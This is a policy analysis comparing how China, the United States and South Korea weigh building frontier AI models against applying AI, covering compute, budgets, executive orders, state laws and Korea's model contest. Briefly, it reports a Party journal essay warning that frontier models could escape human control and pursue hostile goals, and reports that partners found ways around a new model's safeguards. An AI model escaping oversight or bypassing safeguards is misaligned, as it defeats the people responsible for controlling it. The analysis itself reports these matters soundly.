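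Looking only at Horinger understates China's access to compute, though, because Chinese companies also rent capacity abroad. ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity. Rented capacity counts toward the compute Chinese developers can use, but probably not toward what Beijing controls.

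### How scarcity pushes companies toward use

Scarce compute affects how Chinese developers design their models. At the Davos panel, Zhang Yutong, the president of the start-up Moonshot AI, said her company had known from its first day that it did not have "the luxury to just scale up the compute". She said its models were comparable to those of frontier laboratories and used 1 percent of the resources. The figure is the company's own and probably flattering, but the pressure to economise on compute is real. Other Chinese technology leaders cited the compute gap that month when they played down expectations of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

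Chan writes that many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only some of a model's parameters for each piece of text and so needs less computing per answer. Developers also store the parameters as less precise numbers, which shrinks the model but may reduce its quality. American laboratories use these techniques too, but Chan thinks they are more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity.

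A model that is cheap to run is easier to put into a hospital or a call center, so a company that builds one could end up suited to mass deployment without preferring it to frontier research. This is the best argument that necessity explains at least the companies' focus on applications.

State policy shows some of the same pressure. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum, argues that export controls are pushing planners to get more out of hardware the country already has. She cites the national compute network, oversight of local governments, and efforts to move businesses to cloud services. Her argument is plausible, but the program to move computing to western China began before the October 2022 controls.

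Chinese companies are short of money as well as chips. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Export controls therefore explain only part of the constraint, because even without them Alibaba would have much less money than Microsoft to buy chips.

Some people in China deny that the constraint still applies. In August 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that domestic chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs and that Chinese models rivaled American ones, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. If that were true, scarcity could no longer explain why China stresses applications. But Huawei sells these chips itself, and its later behavior suggests they are still scarce. In September 2026 it shelved plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home, as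 Shilov reported.

### What followed the loosening of US chip sales

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell vetted Chinese customers its H200, a much stronger chip than it could previously offer in China. This came close to a natural experiment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Since an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, that would equal about 37 sites the size of Horinger. The council was arguing for keeping the controls, and its figure of three million was hypothetical, not a sales forecast.

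Arcesati observed early in 2026 that Xi Jinping was "not exactly jubilant" about the offer. This suggests that getting more compute was not his government's only aim. She described a mixed approach in which Beijing allows controlled use of foreign chips for more advanced tasks while encouraging data centers to switch to Chinese ones. In her view, self-reliance remained the top goal.

Part of China's chip shortage is therefore Beijing's own doing. Its caution is understandable, since a country that builds its industry on Nvidia chips could lose its supply if Washington changed its policy again. But the decision leaves Chinese model developers with less compute now so that supply will be more secure later. It also means nobody can observe what Chinese companies would do with unlimited foreign chips. The episode suggests that Beijing will accept slower progress on models to gain independence,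 which is a different motive from favouring applications, since those need chips too.

The export controls probably helped to create this priority. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers put semiconductor self-sufficiency first because of two rounds of controls, the first on Huawei and its suppliers and the second on advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but in 2025 Chinese firms supplied 41 percent, about half of that from Huawei. Chan concludes that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term.

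Most of the evidence suggests that leading Chinese companies would train larger models if compute became plentiful. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them, mainly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Developers already build bigger models when they can. By August 2026 Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was the world's largest open model by that measure, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the plausibility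 of that claim as an open question.

Neither case is conclusive. In a mixture-of-experts model, parameters can grow much faster than the compute needed for training, so 2.8 trillion parameters may reflect clever design more than abundant chips. Demand for rented compute does not prove that companies want to do frontier research, either. Everlyn and colleagues report that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, and answering their questions takes many chips. The most useful figure would be the share of new compute that companies use for training. If supply doubled and nearly all of the increase went to serving customers, the idea that Chinese companies are frontier developers held back by scarcity would be doubtful.

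### What the Five-Year Plan says about AGI and chips

The plan's main reference to AGI is a clause in its chapter on compute, algorithms and data. The government encourages work on AI agents and several other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in EUCLERA's translation. A box on brain science adds the aim of building "a brain-inspired general intelligence system". Neither passage gives a date, a budget or a responsible agency.

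Specialists disagree about the significance of the plan's reference to AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), by the China consultancy Sinolytics, traces the idea to the 2017 plan and to an April 2023 discussion in the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, while noting that China had not made AGI an official national goal. Translation may explain part of the disagreement over which document came first, since, as Costigan pointed out, the Chinese phrase can mean "general-purpose" AI.

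The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* makes the strongest claim, that AGI is a top-priority project in the Party's technology planning. One of its examples is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city government and the science ministry. The institute is good evidence that parts of the state pursue AGI, but much weaker evidence that AGI is a top priority, because the Chinese state supports many research institutes. The Wire China, by contrast, calls the idea of a US-China race to AGI powerful but misleading.

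The plan's wording supports a cautious reading. The government asks for exploration of AGI, but it demands "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and three other fields, and promises "unconventional measures" to get them. Other translators, and Chan, translate this as "extraordinary measures". AI models are not among the six fields, although some coverage applied the phrase to AI in general. They appear in the plan's next section, along with quantum technology and biotechnology, in more ordinary language about research and practical applications. There the government promises to develop high-performance AI chips, explore new model designs and study how to interpret models. It also promises feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, but does not commit to building them.

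Government spending may follow the same order of priorities. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that the government was planning up to 500 billion yuan in additional subsidies for semiconductor companies, more than eight times the size of the national AI investment fund. Deployment and frontier training both need chips, so the subsidies don't show which one Beijing prefers. But they suggest that "application-first" is an incomplete description of Chinese technology policy, in which independence from American suppliers seems to rank at least as high as the use of AI.

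Company goals fit the application-first label less well. Chan names Alibaba alongside DeepSeek as a firm that talks about achieving AGI. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "a very plain idea". Such statements are easy to make and help to attract investors and researchers. But it is hard to call a company application-first just because its government has an AI Plus policy, if the company trains ever larger models and says it wants AGI.

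The application-first label therefore fits AI Plus well but China's leading AI companies only loosely. Nearly every country does some application work and some frontier work, so "only in part" is a meaningful answer only if the Chinese state's own frontier work is substantial. If the line on AGI has led to no large program and no compute reserved for frontier training by 2030, the state at least will have been fully application-first, regardless of what DeepSeek's founder hopes to build.

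### A Party journal on the dangers of frontier models

An essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing regards AI merely as a useful industrial tool. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published on 16 November 2026 under the byline Qing Yuan, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warns that during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement in AI, the technology could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The journal's website carried a shorter version with the same warning eleven days later.

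Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The tone was new. Only two months earlier, Beijing had dismissed American warnings that AI could destroy humanity as "fearmongering", The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reported. But policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

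Fear of frontier models could give Beijing another reason to prefer applications, since a model that detects broken yarn in a textile mill is unlikely to escape human control. Qing Yuan does not make this argument. The essay calls for red lines for developers and for AI to always remain under human control, but it also asks governments to leave room for industrial experiments and to make full use of AI in the real economy. It criticizes export controls and does not propose a slowdown.

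Taking the danger seriously could also push Beijing the other way. A leadership that believes in an intelligence explosion may not want the United States to have one first, and might then give frontier training more of its scarce chips. The comprehensive AI law that officials promised the same month will be a better guide to the leadership's thinking than the essay, particularly whether it requires developers to get approval before training the most powerful models.

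## How far United States policy centres on frontier models

On 23 July 2025 the White House released its AI Action Plan, the closest American counterpart to the AI Plus documents. In the official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration wrote that the country must have the most powerful AI systems in the world and must also lead in applying them. Its reasoning, that "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth", would also fit China's strategy. The stated policy is therefore not frontier-first in the strict sense of putting capability ahead of use, though what the government and American companies do could still favour capability.

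The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Six of the 15 headings in the innovation pillar are mostly about using AI in business, manufacturing, science, government or the armed forces, or about preparing workers for it. The heading that deals most directly with making AI more capable, "Advance the Science of AI", contains a single recommendation, to prioritise research that might find new approaches.

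The frontier-first label also fits badly with the White House's view of the bottleneck in AI. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full text in an archive of AI policy documents, the bottleneck is slow adoption, particularly in large, established organizations, and not necessarily the availability of models or tools. The administration named health care as a slow sector and blamed distrust of the technology, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards. It wanted a "try-first" culture across American industry.

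The four recommendations under that heading are less substantial than the diagnosis. Only two would help American businesses adopt AI. The other two call for defense and intelligence agencies to compare their own use of AI with that of rival countries, and to collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects.

### What the executive orders do

The plan consists of recommendations to federal agencies, so it binds no company. Executive orders are stronger because agencies have to follow them. But an order cannot appropriate money or repeal a state's law, and a later president can revoke it, as Trump did with President Biden's main order on AI. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the government's list of AI orders, includes two on data centers and exports, issued the day the plan came out.

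The data center order directs agencies to use FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates permits for large construction projects; to review environmental permitting; and to open federal land to data centers and their power plants. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a review of progress up to 27 August 2026, found that agencies were using these powers. A data center expansion in Richmond became the first such project in FAST-41, and a campus in Ohio followed. The Department of Energy chose four federal sites for a first round of development. At Savannah River in South Carolina, officials picked a company to negotiate a lease for a data center with its own power supply.

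The review found no completed data center and no measurable cut in permitting time attributable to the plan. A year is a short time to build a power plant, so this doesn't prove the plan has failed. Work on the electricity grid is at an earlier stage. The Department of Energy has offered about $1.9 billion for transmission upgrades, and the federal energy regulator has ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large power users.

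The export order (AGORA, *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*) set up a program to sell American chips, models and AI applications abroad as packages. The program had received 78 applications by late August, but the Commerce Department had not named any winning packages.

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, directs the Department of Energy to build a computing platform and train scientific models on federal data. This is probably the nearest thing to a federal model-building program, but it is meant to advance scientific discovery, which is also the first of the six AI Plus fields, rather than to build the best general-purpose model.

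### Frontier models as a security matter

Federal measures specific to frontier models are mostly about security. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to help decide which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

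Cameron (2026), in the Scientific American article *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treated the order as a sharp break with the administration's earlier position. The government had previously talked mainly about removing rules, so the order does shift its attention, but the legal change is small. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. The order also supports adoption by directing the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

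The administration used a compulsory measure the same month. The Wilson Center reports that officials used a temporary export control to limit non-US persons' access to Mythos/Fable, a new system from Claude maker Anthropic, after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. MLex wrote in July that the White House's approach to security vulnerabilities had departed from the Action Plan and was increasing market uncertainty. An AI company deciding when to release a model could reasonably worry more about a sudden export restriction than about the voluntary 30-day period.

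US rhetoric then moved further toward the frontier. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Technology executives signed a separate accord the same day, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

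Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human ability. Federal documents will now use the word for AI in general, which would include a program that sorts benefit claims. From October 2026 onward, the number of official mentions of superintelligence will therefore be misleading as evidence of American priorities.

### The two aims of chip export policy

Export controls are probably the best evidence that American policy puts frontier models first. The Biden administration introduced the current controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to maintain and widen the American AI lead over China. In its Action Plan, the Trump administration called for stricter enforcement and for closing loopholes in the controls on chipmaking equipment.

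But the same pillar of the plan has a second, commercial aim: to get the rest of the world to adopt American hardware, models and standards. The two aims conflict when the customer is Chinese, because selling Nvidia chips to Chinese companies keeps them dependent on an American supplier but also eases their shortage of compute. In December 2025 the United States moved somewhat towards the commercial aim when it decided to allow sales of the H200 to vetted Chinese customers.

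According to the Wilson Center, the administration had made no major revisions to the Biden-era controls by late August 2026. The H200 decision is hard to reconcile with that account unless one reads it as changing who can get a license but not the structure of the rules. Either way, a government that cared only about keeping the best models American would have had little reason to allow H200 sales to China.

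The controls also slow the deployment of AI in China, since running models takes chips too.

### What private companies spend

The largest sums in American AI come from companies. Five of them expect to make up to $828 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon accounts for $220 billion, Alphabet for up to $205 billion, Microsoft for about $170 billion, Meta for up to $145 billion and SpaceX for up to $88 billion. The total is approaching the roughly $1 trillion the United States is spending on defense this fiscal year.

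*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the range at $720 billion to $740 billion without SpaceX. The same four companies were forecasting about $640 billion in January, so the $650 billion that commentators cited in the spring is now too low. In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Microsoft recently cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. This suggests that construction and equipment are limiting the companies at least as much as money is, and federal permits and grid rules could make a difference to construction.

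Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also committed to spending more than $3 trillion on data centers, leases and energy, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, citing Bloomberg. They may find this spending hard to sustain. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had a combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital investment) of about $62 billion over twelve months, down 70 percent from a year earlier.

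These figures are weaker evidence of a bet on frontier models than much of the commentary suggests. Capital spending covers everything a company builds, and only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter was for its cloud business. Cloud data centers are used to serve customers as well as to train models. Amazon justified its plans to investors by pointing to businesses that want to run both AI and ordinary computing on its servers. Meta told investors that its Muse AI was very compute-intensive to run, which concerns serving users rather than training models. Fitzgerald, who tracks how often the companies mention superintelligence when they report results, counted no mentions by Amazon or Google.

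The companies' spending forecasts do not separate training from use, so outsiders cannot tell what share goes to frontier research. American companies appear to be building a huge amount of general-purpose compute and devoting a large part of it to the most capable models because customers will pay for them. Private investors chose this spending. The federal government has made it easier by clearing land and cutting rules, but it did not order the spending and could not easily redirect it.

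Some of the Action Plan's work has fallen to the private sector. For example, the administration proposed a better financial market for compute, so that a start-up or university could buy computing time without signing a long contract with a cloud company. A year later, the Wilson Center found no such federal market. In August 2026, Nvidia and six financial institutions signed preliminary agreements to set up platforms that would finance computing infrastructure as an investable asset. These platforms might eventually widen access to compute, but they are designed more for investors than for universities.

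### What became of the adoption measures

For each of the plan's main recommendations on adoption, the table shows what agencies had done by August 2026, according to the Wilson Center's review, and the closest measure in AI Plus.

| Instrument | Action Plan | Progress by August 2026 | Nearest AI Plus measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| National target | None | None | 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 for smart devices and AI agents |
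| Test sites | Regulatory sandboxes or AI "centers of excellence" | Research grants for testbeds in farming, transport and other fields; a request that Congress expand sandboxes | More than 30 national pilot bases |
| Sector standards | National standards in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture | The review names no finished sector standard | Sector plans, with standards drawn from pilot bases |
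| Workers | AI skills in training programs, tax-free employer training, rapid retraining | An AI literacy framework, an apprenticeship portal, about $50 million in retraining grants | Promises to monitor jobs at risk and adapt social security |
| Manufacturing | Investment through existing research and defense programs; talks on robot and drone supply chains | A chip research program that now accepts projects on AI-enabled manufacturing | 1,000 industrial agents and 1,000 model enterprises by 2027 |
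| Government use | Easier procurement; frontier models for all staff who could benefit | Shared purchasing tools and negotiated access to commercial AI | More purchases of compute and domestic technology; state firms as early users |

The American measures are real but small. The five companies are investing $50 million about every half hour at this year's rate. Much of the worker agenda also depends on money that agencies already have, since the plan repeatedly directs them to use available discretionary funds and existing legal authority. China's manufacturing plan also relies on existing funding channels.

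Research has received somewhat more support. The National Science Foundation announced a $400 million network of automated laboratories that scientists can operate remotely, about $380 million of it public money. The foundation's program for sharing computing resources, the National AI Research Resource, has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students.

The strongest American order on AI adoption applies to federal employees. The Action Plan calls for requiring agencies, as far as practicable, to provide frontier language models and training to every employee whose work could benefit. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, has since created a shared AI service called USAi and negotiated government-wide deals with AI suppliers. But federal auditors found that four agencies, including the General Services Administration, were not systematically collecting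 lessons from their AI purchases, which makes later purchases harder to improve.

The plan goes further with the Pentagon, telling it to list workflows that AI could automate and to try to switch permanently to the AI version of any workflow it automates successfully. It also recommends agreements to give the military priority access to private computing in a national emergency. A later presidential memorandum directs national security agencies to speed up their access to advanced models. In defense, the government wants both the best models and wide use of them, so it hardly has to choose between advancing frontier models and applying them.

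The Wilson Center counted 103 recommendations across the plan's three pillars. It judged seven complete, 54 partly carried out and nine in progress, and could not verify the remaining 33 from public records. The low number completed is more significant because the center is broadly sympathetic to the plan. It found that agencies did best where they could satisfy a recommendation by publishing something, such as guidance or a call for proposals, and worse where success required construction or congressional funding. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later*, which counts more than 90 actions in the plan, emphasizes that several have become working programs. Both accounts can be right, since a program can operate for a year without much effect on how many businesses use AI. The totals also cover subjects as varied as biosecurity and power lines, so they don't show what share of the adoption measures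 is complete.

### How much difference a national target would make

The United States has no counterpart to China's 70 and 90 percent targets, which is the clearest difference between the two countries' policies on paper. How much this difference matters in practice is less clear, because China has published no formula for the percentages and its Five-Year Plan sets no binding target for AI use.

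A Chinese target can matter because ministries, provinces and state firms plan around it. The US government owns no steelmaker or oil company that it could press to adopt AI first. If Trump announced that 90 percent of American firms should use AI agents by 2030, federal agencies could change their own purchasing and adjust some grants, but they would have few ways to get a private hospital chain to use them.

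The Action Plan asks the National Institute of Standards and Technology to help measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in particular industries. This is a better measure than a penetration rate. If the agency did this well, officials could learn where adoption was worth paying for.

China's government is therefore more organized than Washington in promoting AI use. American policy has similar adoption goals, but backs most of them with weaker instruments and less money. Washington mostly leaves both adoption and frontier models to companies, and little in the federal record suggests that it neglects adoption because it spends its own budget on frontier models. Companies have put far more effort into building compute than the government has put into promoting adoption.

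### State laws and the search for a federal one

Congress has not passed a general AI law, only narrower measures such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images shared without the subject's consent, including deepfakes. States have filled part of the gap. Their lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, from disclosure rules and safety tests to bans on new data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*.

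The administration sees these state laws as an obstacle. In December 2025 Trump signed the *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (official version, AGORA), which set up a process for identifying state laws to challenge and linked the results to federal grants. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force solely to contest such laws. It can sue, but a state law stays in force unless a court blocks it, the state repeals it or Congress overrides it. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt at such an override since the order and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

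In November 2025, Republicans in Congress were again circulating language to block states from enforcing their AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would replace some state AI laws. The request also covered child protection, worker training and more regulatory sandboxes.

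The most developed proposal came in June from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their draft would override state laws for three years and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page text that would freeze state laws on AI development and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) notes that the draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law, which would protect them from cancellation by a future president.

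This draft was closer to a frontier policy than most of the Action Plan, because its main bargain would have given the companies that build the largest models relief from state rules in exchange for accepting federal audits. It would have helped a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI tool less, since it would have left most concerns about liability and patient privacy unresolved. By September more members of Congress were willing to regulate AI development, but in the NPR report *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) did not expect a law to pass quickly.

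### Local votes and the new Congress

AI is unpopular with American voters. The Council on Foreign Relations cites polling in which 26 percent felt positive about it and 46 percent felt negative. Candidates have appealed to this feeling by campaigning on electricity bills. Abigail Spanberger won the Virginia governorship in 2025 after arguing that data centers should "pay their fair share" for power, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, took up a similar promise for 2026, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*.

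In the November 2026 elections, local voters also voted against data centers in ballot measures. These votes make the national expansion slower and less predictable in some places, while falling AI share prices have already made investors more nervous. The votes will not stop the expansion by themselves, because developers can often build in another county.

A federal law like the one the White House proposed in March would not reverse these votes, because the proposal leaves zoning to the states. Building on federal land can partly avoid local opposition, and sites with their own power supply, such as the one planned at Savannah River, would also put less strain on the grid that neighbors pay for. But the government has only a handful of such projects under way.

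The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the same elections and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the result could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe. Oversight is likely to come first, because the new majority can hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies without the president's agreement. A federal standard would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

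## South Korea's attempt to build its own models and apply them in industry

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, took office in June 2025 promising to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, after the United States and China. That December his chief AI adviser, Ha Jung-woo, told The Asia Business Daily that South Korea belonged to a third group of countries with the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Singapore, and that he wanted an undisputed third place. A ranking by the British outlet Tortoise Media put South Korea fifth. Ha added that if third place proved too hard, South Korea could join other middle powers in a "Top Three Alliance".

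South Korea is far behind the United States and China in AI. American developers produced 40 "notable" AI models in 2024, Chinese developers 15 and South Korean developers one, according to Chang's *The Lee Jae-myung Administration's Artificial Intelligence Promotion Policy*, a paper for Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation. Private AI investment in South Korea was $1.3 billion, about one-eightieth of the American figure. South Korea's model count has since improved. By August 2026, Epoch AI had classed four models from a single government contest as notable. The investment gap is harder to close, and it helps explain why the state has taken on so much of the work.

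### The action plan

The National AI Strategy Committee, which reports directly to the president, published a draft action plan on 15 December 2025. The draft had 98 tasks for ministries and was open for public comment until 4 January, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Leap Action Plan Announced*. The committee approved the final version, with 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations, on 25 February 2026, according to Financial News' *Action Plan to Become a Top Three Global AI Power Kicks Off* (2026). China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan two weeks later, so the South Korean plan can't have been a response to the final Chinese text.

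The plan combines the American focus on building models with the Chinese focus on applying them. Ministries are to develop "world-class" general-purpose models domestically, as well as specialized models for health care and biotechnology. They are also to bring AI into industry, public administration and the regions, a program the government calls AX. By 2030 the government wants South Korea to rank first in the world in physical AI and first in manufacturing, but it has said little about how to measure either.

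Some of the smaller tasks are more concrete. Schools at every level will have to teach AI. Developers will be able to train models on copyrighted works first and compensate the owners later, unless an owner has explicitly refused. Ha said the plan specifies which ministries must secure computing equipment, how much and by when, and which must start AI projects in industry, education or welfare. These deadlines bind ministries, not companies. The American plan is similar in that respect but less specific about timing.

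### Public money, company money and pledges

South Korean AI announcements often present very different kinds of funding together. The government proposed 10.1 trillion won for AI in its 2026 budget. For 2027, the science ministry alone requested 9.4 trillion won, 84 percent more than it had in 2026, according to Seo (2026), *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* ("Science ministry to put 9.4 trillion into AI next year"). Seo reports that this is 57 percent of all government AI spending, which implies a total of about 16.5 trillion won, or roughly $12 billion.

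Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, at a record total of 825 trillion won. The AI figures here come from the September proposal, so some may have changed. Park (2026), in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* ("Parliament passes record 825 trillion won budget"), reported that the parties agreed to cut the new Future Response Fund's spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion. Research spending lost only about 75 billion won of 39.5 trillion.

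| Item | Amount | Whose money | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the 2026 budget | 10.1 trillion won | Public | Amount originally proposed for this year |
| AI in the 2027 budget | About 16.5 trillion won | Public | September proposal; parliament has passed the overall budget |
| Frontier AI project, state share | 4.7 trillion won, within the 2027 total | Public, as equity | September proposal; no developer announced |
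| Frontier AI project, private share | About 11 trillion won | Private | Not yet raised, as of late October |
| Public Growth Fund | 150 trillion won over five years, for seven fields | Public and private | More than 8 trillion won had gone to AI firms by November |
| Nvidia chips | About 260,000 | Mostly four company groups | Purchases planned over several years |

The largest funding figure is for the Public Growth Fund, which the government launched in late 2025 to support seven fields, including AI, batteries and biotechnology. The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026) reported that the fund plans to put more than 10 trillion won into AI-related sectors in 2027. Its support for AI firms so far combines direct investment with other financing. A loan that a chip company repays isn't comparable to a grant for a research laboratory, so adding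 the fund's total to the AI budget would be misleading.

The chips also belong mostly to companies. When Nvidia announced the sale in October 2025, it assigned up to 50,000 of the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, to the government and the rest to Samsung, SK, Hyundai Motor and Naver. Ha said the government could not direct how companies use theirs but could reduce their risk by creating demand through vouchers and public projects. The government had separately secured 13,000 GPUs through a supplementary budget, and Ha said start-ups and researchers would get access to these from the first half of 2026.

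The government also groups some of its spending into three "mega-projects" in semiconductors, physical AI and AI data centers. The science ministry proposed 796 billion won for its share of these projects in 2027, up from 298 billion. Across all ministries, the proposal included 2.6 trillion won for physical AI trials and another 2.6 trillion for a special semiconductor industry account, according to Kim (2026), in *총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설* ("Spending up 12.8 percent; new 162 trillion won fund").

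Kim also explains how the government can afford this. A boom in semiconductor sales has raised tax revenue so much that the government expects to collect 162 trillion won more in 2027 than the ten-year trend would predict. It plans to raise spending by 12.8 percent and still reduce the deficit, by its main measure, from 3.9 percent of GDP to 0.1 percent. Much of the demand for South Korean memory comes from companies building AI data centers, so foreign AI investment is indirectly paying for South Korea's own. If those companies cut their orders, the government could lose revenue just as its AI projects needed a second round of funding.

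### The contest to build a national model

In June 2025 the science ministry began a contest to develop foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. According to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), the ministry wanted a domestic model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading ones. Chang puts the program's cost at about 530 billion won by 2027. Much of the support is computing time, and the ministry removes teams at each stage so that the remaining teams can have more of it.

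The ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. It cut Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026. Naver's removal was a surprise, since it runs South Korea's largest search engine and had been building language models for years. The ministry ruled that Naver's entry wasn't independent enough, because its image-processing component used trained parameters from Qwen, a model family from China's Alibaba. The ministry then gave a vacant place to Motif Technologies, a start-up.

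The four remaining teams submitted new models for a second evaluation, which the ministry announced on 18 August. The scores below, reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026), are from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests.

| Team | Model | Index score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
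| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

The ministry thus eliminated the team with by far the best index score. Its model, Motif 3, ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). This could happen because benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert assessments for 35 and user evaluations for 25. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 4 points on benchmarks, 2.4 on expert assessments and 5 on user evaluations.

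The international index accounted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and a South Korean agency's own tests accounted for the other 15. If the ministry converted the index score proportionally, Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index gave it a 4-point lead in the contest, and its 10-point lead over Upstage gave it 2.5. A slightly lower score from users could cancel either lead. The vice minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, said Motif had done somewhat worse on usability and applicability. The ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management, SK Telecom's for its performance in mathematics and Korean and its large commercial deployments, and Upstage's for its links with the web portal Daum and a domestic chip designer.

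This is a defensible way to choose a model for hospitals and government offices, where working well in Korean may matter more than a few points on a mathematics test. It fits less well with a contest whose stated goal was to reach 95 percent of the performance of the world's best models. The ministry had in effect favored application in a program for building models.

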